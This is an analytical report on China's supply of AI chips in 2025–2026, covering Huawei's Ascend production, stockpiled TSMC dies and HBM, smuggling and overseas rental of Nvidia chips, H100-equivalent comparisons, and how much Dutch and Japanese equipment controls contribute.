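Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 but later ordered from it through another company, Sophgo. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024, in breach of American export controls. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC that can be used in both the 910B and the 910C.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was enough for every Ascend made in 2024 and 2025. The chips made in those two years contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. Because some dies are lost in assembly, Huawei needed 2.5 to 2.8 million. It also used dies from SMIC, but it could have made the same number of chips in those years without them. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

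Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Including other suppliers and routes, China obtained 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB), so this would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before any assembly losses.

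Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of this stock of memory, or 166 million GB. It estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs with HBM, which took 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that number because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved some of the stock for 2026.

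Both stocks came from factories outside China, so restricting China's access to chipmaking machines could not have reduced them. The figure of 800,000 Ascends, which some people cite as proof that the equipment controls failed, largely reflects what TSMC and Samsung made. TechInsights took apart the 910C in 2025 and found TSMC dies alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company.

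The supply from TSMC may not have stopped entirely. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets networking chips and server processors made at TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend. In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned of a loophole in the American rule that requires chip factories to check their customers, and cited reporting that an unknown number of advanced chips may be reaching China through it.

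### The smaller of two limits

Huawei can finish only as many chips as the scarcer part allows:

$$\text{chips} = \text{packaging yield} \times \min\left(\frac{\text{good logic dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{memory stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}}\right)$$

Patel and colleagues calculated that the dies available in 2025 were enough for 1,175,000 finished chips, but the available memory was enough for only 805,000. By those figures, memory limited production, and dies for 370,000 chips went unused.

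Epoch AI's later estimate of the memory stock complicates this. If Huawei ended 2025 with enough HBM for another 430,000 910Cs, it could have made about 1.23 million chips that year, slightly more than the dies allowed. The evidence doesn't show whether Huawei was rationing memory it could not easily replace or whether packaging or yield problems held production back. In the first case, memory limited the total for 2025 and 2026 together, even though it didn't run out in 2025.

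For 2026 the calculation has to treat each model separately, because they use different memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million breaks down like this:

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker |
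| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Memory is clearly the limit for Ascend chips that use Chinese HBM. At about 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC can make the dies for 240,000 Ascend 950s a year from 1,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI thinks there is enough Chinese HBM for the same number of 950DTs. So between 2 and 5 percent of SMIC's estimated advanced output would use up all the HBM that Huawei gets from Chinese factories.

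The 950PR doesn't need HBM, and CXMT makes plenty of the slower memory it uses, so the supply of logic dies matters more for this model. The next table shows how many wafers a month SMIC would need for all 1.5 million chips, using the good dies per wafer calculated earlier from different phone-chip yields. It assumes that no TSMC dies are left for the 910C, so it overstates the number of wafers needed.

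| Assumed yield of a phone die | Wafers a month for 1.07 million 950s | For 430,000 910Cs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,700 | 29,900 | 41,600 |
| 70% | 4,500 | 6,400 | 10,900 |
| 80% | 3,000 | 3,300 | 6,300 |

SMIC could easily supply 10,900 wafers a month if it has the monthly capacity of 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. If Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is right and phones take most of those wafers, the supply of logic dies would already be limiting how many 950PRs Huawei can make. Whether China is short of AI dies in 2026 therefore depends mostly on which capacity estimate is correct and on SMIC's yields, which it does not publish.

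Logic could become the main limit for chips with HBM too, but probably not very soon. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Since a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, roughly four times as much Chinese HBM would reach chips in 2027 as in 2026. The 2027 supply would be enough for about a million chips like the 950DT, whose dies would require only about 4,000 SMIC wafers a month. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028. It notes that Huawei could pair more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, but this would take more silicon per chip and might shift the shortage to SMIC's wafers.

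### Did output fall in 2026?

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that, without more smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected China to have enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs but enough memory for no more than 300,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is five times as high.

Their forecast for Chinese-made memory has been close so far. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000 950DTs. But they expected the foreign stock to run out around the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks enough remained for hundreds of thousands of 910Cs. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

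Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR, a chip designed for "prefill," the stage in which a language model reads a prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved, so slow memory hampers it less than it hampers writing the answer. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, about half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory and 40 percent of the 950DT's. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from these specifications and from a purported photograph, in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

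Epoch AI's figures give 750,000 chips with HBM for 2026, down from 800,000 the year before. So the number of these chips fell as predicted, but only slightly, and the 950PR more than made up for the fall. Epoch AI's total for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, implies that a 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 for only 0.5, so total computing power rose by roughly half while the number of chips nearly doubled.

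The 1.5 million is still an estimate, and news from the autumn of 2026 casts doubt on the 950DTs in particular. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei had already raised the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 percent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000 (*Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, China Economic Review, 2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own HBM and told some that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. This strongly suggests that Huawei lacks a secure Chinese supply of HBM.

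The 80,000 chips with smuggled memory are even less certain. Stan describes one smuggling route, first reported by The Information. American rules ban exports of HBM by itself, but whether they ban a finished package depends on its processor. One smuggler gets packaging firms outside China to attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for any data centre. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder to remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

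Epoch AI estimated the smuggled volume from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000, or more than $100 per GB. If the distributors also charged much more than $15 per GB in 2026, their revenue would represent far less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 would be too high. But other smugglers may have supplied additional memory.

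### Does Chinese memory depend on Dutch and Japanese machines?

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory of computers, which CXMT already produces in large quantities by multi-patterning. Wang and colleagues think CXMT can also move to its next process generation without EUV, as the American memory maker Micron did at the same stage, though production will be harder. The Dutch refusal to license EUV therefore probably raises CXMT's costs and lowers its yields, but does not stop it from making HBM.

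A shortage of immersion scanners doesn't explain the lack of HBM either. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use only 30,000 of its roughly 350,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026. CXMT could make more HBM dies with its existing scanners by making less ordinary DRAM, but it has little commercial reason to do so. Ordinary DRAM is more profitable at current prices and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's stock-market prospectus does not mention HBM, although Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards it.

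To turn DRAM into HBM, a factory also has to connect the dies vertically. It etches deep holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres (thinner than a sheet of paper), cuts it into dies, and bonds eight or more of them in a stack. The table combines Epoch AI's list of die-stacking machines with what Patel and colleagues report about bonding.

| Step | Main suppliers | Can China buy the machines? |
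|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | From Tokyo Electron, not from Lam |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Controlled |
| Grinding the wafer thin | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Mostly |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic and others | Yes |
| Bonding the stack | Hanmi, a South Korean company | Not the advanced models, but older ones work more slowly |

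Japan could restrict the etching machines too, but the effect might take years to appear. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are also developing machines to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. The copper-filling machines are a more likely bottleneck because the governments control them, but there is no public count of how many CXMT has.

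Low yield is a more obvious problem. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues had already modelled CXMT's yield for the older HBM3 at about 25 percent, assuming that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 percent of the eight-die stacks built from good dies survive.

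Taller stacks lower the yield further. If 70 percent of eight-die stacks survive and every layer carries the same risk, each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. Only 59 percent of twelve-die stacks would then survive, and the overall yield would fall from 25 to about 20 percent, even if the DRAM dies were no worse.

Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to export controls. Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026) mentions restrictions on critical equipment as an obstacle to China's expansion. Wang and colleagues suspect that both equipment and inexperience limit the yield of the DRAM dies, but they see stacking as the main obstacle, and CXMT and its packaging partners face fewer controls in stacking. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay to technical barriers and China's own requirement to use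 domestic suppliers. If that requirement is slowing CXMT, part of the delay comes from Chinese policy, though fear of further controls is one reason for the policy.

The Dutch and Japanese controls therefore seem to be a fairly small cause of the HBM shortage. China urgently needs CXMT's memory because the United States stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM there.

### Huawei's Chinese rivals

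Huawei also competes for wafers and memory with other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, so these rivals may be short of dies even if Huawei is not.

Competition for memory is growing. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028. Cambricon and T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Alibaba may be well placed to get some because it is a large customer of CXMT and owns nearly 4 percent of the company. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened, and it has raised the price of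 its next chip by 20 to 30 percent.

Competition for SMIC's wafers makes the Ascend count an incomplete measure of China's AI chip supply. If SMIC moves a wafer from Huawei to Cambricon, the number of Ascends falls but China still gets AI chips from that wafer, though it may get fewer because Cambricon's yield is reportedly low.

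## How much less computing power do Chinese AI labs have?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese labs are much better supplied than that, because they also buy, smuggle and rent Nvidia chips. In its December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six or seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. Chips from Chinese companies supplied only about a third of the computing power available to Chinese labs around the end of 2025, and many of those chips contained dies from Taiwan.

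### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations a second:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which makes it worth about 0.79 of an H100. In 2026, Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s supply roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents and its 430,000 Ascend 910Cs another 340,000, which gives the total of 880,000.

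Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, or an average of 3.9 H100s per chip. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is 6.6 times as powerful, so Nvidia's chips provide 26 times as much computing power in total. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its chips provide only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

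Some 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 come from chips with foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. Without them, its share would be about 2 percent.

These figures all reflect performance on paper. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60 percent as well as an H100, rather than the 79 percent its specifications suggest. If every Ascend fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's total would fall from 880,000 to about 670,000. Much of the shortfall probably comes from software. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which can leave chips idle while they wait for data or instructions.

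The count in H100-equivalents also understates the performance of Nvidia's newer chips relative to Huawei's for labs that can use 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which the count ignores.

The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory). When a language model writes an answer, the chips must read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text, so they often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's and Huawei's bandwidth only for Ascends with Chinese-made HBM. Over those chips, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200 times in arithmetic but 71 times in bandwidth.

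By the same figures, all 1.5 million Ascends together have roughly 3.9 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, counting 1.6 for each 950PR, 3.2 for each 910C and 4 for each 950DT. Nvidia's output comes to about 68 million, or 18 times as much. Huawei is therefore still very far behind in chips for answering users, though by less than the H100-equivalents imply.

### Where the labs get their computing power

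Nvidia's lead over Huawei doesn't measure American labs' lead over Chinese ones, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, including China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power that Chinese organisations can use, including chips in other countries. Its ranges are meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
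|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the world's leading chip designers had produced by then. It includes chips that have since burned out, so the working computing power is somewhat lower.

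A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on the work that Chinese AI companies need to do, and also reached 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately and compared results only afterwards. Still, the second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and the close match is probably partly luck. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to another possible check, a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, reasonably close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

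### Nvidia chips bought legally

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit US export limits, which the government then lowered. After the rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which was as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but high memory bandwidth.

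Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving users. The table therefore understates how useful these chips were to a company that runs a chatbot. The US government later licensed more H20s, but only in limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress.

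In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the new licensing that made deliveries possible in January 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

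The Chinese government was a large part of the reason for the shortage, and export controls on chipmaking machines don't explain that part. The government wants companies to use Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China, although it holds some American licences. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips held up in Hong Kong have roughly two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

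Chinese companies can still buy some Nvidia workstation chips. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports orders for more than two million units of an upcoming model, the RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026. The report is thin, and Chinese regulators are questioning whether companies need the chips. But Epoch AI notes that the related RTX Pro 6000 roughly matches Huawei's 950PR on paper. If the 5500 did too, two million would supply more computing power than all of Huawei's chips for 2026.

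### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is lower than most recent estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI says its median would be about a third of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk's share is 16 percent. Leaving rented chips out of ChinaTalk's total raises its share to 25 percent, which removes about half of the difference.

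*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is enough power for 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the number of H100-equivalents could be higher. The figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it seems to include chips that arrived in 2026, when the value of suspicious shipments rose sharply.

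### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese lab can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet almost as easily as one in Shanghai, and until November 2026 this was generally legal if the chip's owner was not Chinese. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved some of their training to foreign-owned data centres outside China, according to TechSpot. China Money Network reports that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle.

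Nobody outside the industry knows the total. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power, close to ChinaTalk's 36 percent. The Institute for Progress expected the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

That forecast predates a new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere to have a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second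 by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule had effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell how much capacity Chinese labs will lose, because that depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

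### Why machine controls reach only part of the supply

Restrictions on chipmaking machines can reduce only the computing power from Chinese factories, which is at most the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the table's first row. About 700,000 of these are Ascends, and Huawei had enough TSMC dies for all the Ascends it made in 2024 and 2025. If it had used only those dies, the remaining Chinese chips would be 7 percent of the labs' total. Huawei also used SMIC dies, so the share made in Chinese factories is between 7 and 32 percent, though some of Huawei's rivals have had chips made abroad too.

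If better machines had let Chinese companies make twice as many chips by the end of 2025, Chinese AI labs would have had at most 32 percent more computing power, based on ChinaTalk's figures. They might have gained less, because the Chinese government would have had even less reason to let in Nvidia chips.

Chinese chip production affects the American lead more if the United States closes China's other routes to computing power. In Rhodium Group's model, effective enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales, would double the American lead in 2027 from 6 to 12 times. After that, the lead depends largely on Chinese chip production. In 2030 it would be 17 times if production grows slowly, or 5 times if it grows quickly. In a softer scenario, where Chinese firms could rent chips from large American cloud companies, the 2030 lead would be 5 times with slow growth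 or 3 times with fast growth.

### What the labs say about shortages

Tencent and Alibaba have warned investors about the November rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that reduced access to advanced chips could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he added. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. The warnings are fairly credible, since neither company gains from telling shareholders that it will grow more slowly. But both men were talking about access to American chips, so their remarks provide little information about SMIC's lack of machines.

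Chinese chips also appear to be scarce. Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* (Liang, 2026). Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. He expects Moonshot and MiniMax, two start-ups without large data centres of their own, to suffer most, because they would have to rent from competitors such as Alibaba.

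Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, reportedly rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Grunewald attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and DeepSeek are reportedly preparing data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips.

A waiting list shows that demand exceeds supply, but it doesn't show how much supply the controls removed. China Money Network puts the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million in 2026, including about a million made abroad, and demand at more than five million. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million in 2025. Supply seems to have doubled in a year and still fallen behind demand, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending far more on AI than before.

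### Training and serving users

A shortage of Nvidia chips hurts training more than serving users. Pre-training, the longest stage of building a model, can use tens of thousands of chips for a single calculation. The chips exchange results continually, so a slow connection or badly written code can leave thousands of them idle. Serving is easier to divide, because a company can give each group of chips its own user requests, and the other groups keep working when one fails.

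Training on Chinese chips can be difficult. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Chinese chips have made some progress since then. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) describes five models that use them at some stage, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-Image and Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview. But as of June 2026, she knew of no developer that had pre-trained a top Chinese model on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, however, says that Chinese chips are increasingly used to both train and serve the country's open models. The two accounts are compatible if labs mostly use Chinese chips for smaller models and for post-training, the shorter stage in which a model learns to follow instructions.

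Chinese chips are already widely used for serving models. According to Tom's Hardware, they are real competition for Nvidia in serving, though not in training. Huawei also has an advantage in very large systems. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips so that any of them can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, in which distant chips communicate more slowly. The slower communication makes these systems a poor fit for some work, but many current models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text. Spreading the experts over many weak chips can work well because the messages between them are small.

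Fewer SMIC-made chips should therefore first reduce the labs' capacity for answering users. Training would suffer indirectly, because every Ascend chip that serves a chatbot can free an Nvidia chip for training. The November rule probably threatens training more directly, at least at companies that moved their training abroad. Distant chips still seem useful for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to them. The chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to each other, and they can all sit in one Malaysian building.

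### Strong models with less computing power

The obvious objection is that Chinese labs keep releasing very good models. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier and cites GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. These successes would be surprising if the controls had left Chinese labs desperately short of computing power.

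A good Chinese model does rule out the strongest claims about the controls, but it is weak evidence about its developer's chip supply. The developer may have trained it on Nvidia chips in another country. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials began to map how Chinese firms rent such chips. A lab can also save computing power by training its model on a stronger model's answers.

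A lab's output also depends on how efficiently it uses its chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 units of text per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A lab with good engineers could therefore make up for a large difference in hardware. Chinese labs have a strong reason to look for such efficiency gains because their chips are scarce, but American labs can use most of them too, particularly when Chinese labs publish their methods. If two labs are equally efficient, the one with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more people.

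The size of the largest data centres is better evidence of a gap. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, with up to 286 megawatts for its AI servers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

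China seems able to house and power many more AI chips than it can get. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. That gap, a little over two to one, is much smaller than the gap in AI computing power.

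## How much of the effect is due to the Netherlands and Japan?

The Dutch refusal to license EUV scanners probably accounts for most of the effect of Dutch and Japanese controls on China's supply of AI chips so far. The rules the two countries have introduced since 2023 have added less, because Chinese factories stockpiled machines and could still buy scanners good enough for 7 nm chips. American bans on selling AI chips and HBM to China explain more of Chinese AI labs' shortage of computing power than any rule on chipmaking machines.

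### Why the shares don't add up

No one can split the effect into percentages for the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, because the effect of each country's ban depends on what the others do.

Chinese factories need some machines that only one country sells and others that several countries sell, which makes it hard to divide the effect of the controls among countries. Suppose a 7 nm line needs a scanner that only a Dutch company sells and an etch machine that only an American company sells, and both governments ban the sale. Lifting only one ban wouldn't let the line run, so neither ban has any effect when measured by what would happen without it, although together they stop the line. Now suppose that an American and a Japanese company both sell a suitable etch machine, and both governments ban it. Lifting either ban would restore the supply, so each country seems responsible for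 the whole effect and the shares add up to 200 percent.

The timing of the controls makes their effects even harder to separate. American, Japanese, Dutch and then more American rules took effect between October 2022 and November 2023. A factory needs several quarters to bring new machines into full production, so output figures can't isolate the effect of any one rule. American bans on chips also affect the same outcomes, in different directions. The ban on Nvidia's best chips reduced the labs' computing power, but it also gave Huawei extra customers, which probably raised Ascend production. The HBM ban then reduced Ascend production.

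The United States also pressed for the allied rules. Douglas Fuller's *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023) describes an unspoken American threat to bring ASML's scanners under US law if talks with Japan and the Netherlands failed, which Washington could do by lowering the share of American content at which that law applies. One can therefore attribute a Dutch rule to the Netherlands, which wrote it, or to the United States, which asked for it. Comparing specific policies avoids this problem because it only requires working out what China could have bought under each.

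### Three other policies

The table compares present policy with three alternatives. Under "no allied controls", the Netherlands and Japan never restrict anything, while the United States keeps its rules for American machines. Under "only EUV refused", the Dutch decision of 2019 stands but the rules of 2023 to 2025 don't exist. Under "full alignment", both countries copy the American rules, including the ban on supplying any equipment to advanced factories.

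| Can China buy it? | Present policy | No allied controls | Only EUV refused | Full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No | Yes, from ASML | No | No |
| NXT:2000i and later | No | Yes, from ASML | Yes, from ASML | No |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i, and similar Nikon models | For older chips only | Yes | Yes | For older chips only |
| Etch, deposition and cleaning tools on the Dutch and Japanese lists | With a licence | Yes, from Tokyo Electron, ASM International and others | Yes, from the same firms | No |
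| Unlisted tools, dry scanners and DUV tracks | Yes | Yes | Yes | For older chips only |
| Dutch and Japanese parts and servicing | Yes, some with a licence | Yes | Yes | For older chips only |
| Link that would change most | – | Transistor density | Yield, perhaps capacity | Capacity and working time of machines |

Without allied controls, the big difference would be China's access to EUV machines. Chinese factories could respond to bans on most other machines by stocking up, choosing an older model or going to another supplier. They could do none of this with EUV, because ASML is the only maker and has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Whatever China has lost by not having EUV is due to Dutch licensing policy alone.

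The loss is mainly in density. If EUV had allowed SMIC to match the 5 nm process behind Nvidia's H100 by now, each wafer would carry about 22 percent more transistors than with N+3. Matching the process for Nvidia's newest chips would double the transistor count, but this seems out of reach, because SMIC was already at least two years behind in 2020 and would still have had no American etch or inspection machines.

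The effect on the labs would have been smaller. Dies from Chinese factories supplied between 7 and 32 percent of the labs' computing power at the end of 2025. If those dies had provided 22 percent more computing power, the labs' total would have been 1.5 to 7 percent higher. This effect will grow as Chinese chips replace foreign ones. The estimate leaves out any gain in yield, which could be large for N+3, but more good dies would not have meant more Ascends with HBM in 2026, because the supply of memory limits their number.

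If the Netherlands had refused to export only EUV machines, Chinese factories would have bought the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which place each pattern more accurately than the NXT:1980i. That would have improved yield, especially at N+3, but hardly raised the number of wafers, since China already has more immersion scanners than SMIC needs for its present 7 nm output.

The 2023 rules may even have left China with more scanners in the short run. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese factories hold 343 of ASML's immersion scanners (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML's sales shares imply that around 150 of them arrived in 2023 and 2024, when buyers knew the rules were tightening. Without that pressure, some would have arrived later or not at all.

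The effect of Japan's controls on etch and deposition tools is harder to judge. In October 2022, no foreign company made substitutes for the eleven types of American machine that Washington restricted first. Tokyo Electron has since had four years to develop some, and SMIC would have been eager to buy them. If the equipment SMIC lacked in early 2026 included such Japanese substitutes, Japan's rules are limiting its capacity now, but the missing machines could just as well be American. Fuller doubts that the Japanese rules are strict, because they cover equipment "designed for" advanced chips, not all equipment capable of making them.

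Under full alignment, SMIC's advanced factories would lose Tokyo Electron's unlisted machines and tracks, ASML's dry scanners, and both companies' engineers and parts. They could turn to Naura and AMEC for etch and deposition and to Kingsemi for tracks, though yields would probably be lower. They would have no alternative supplier of scanners. The losses would affect planned expansion first and existing output later, depending on how long the factories could maintain the machines themselves.

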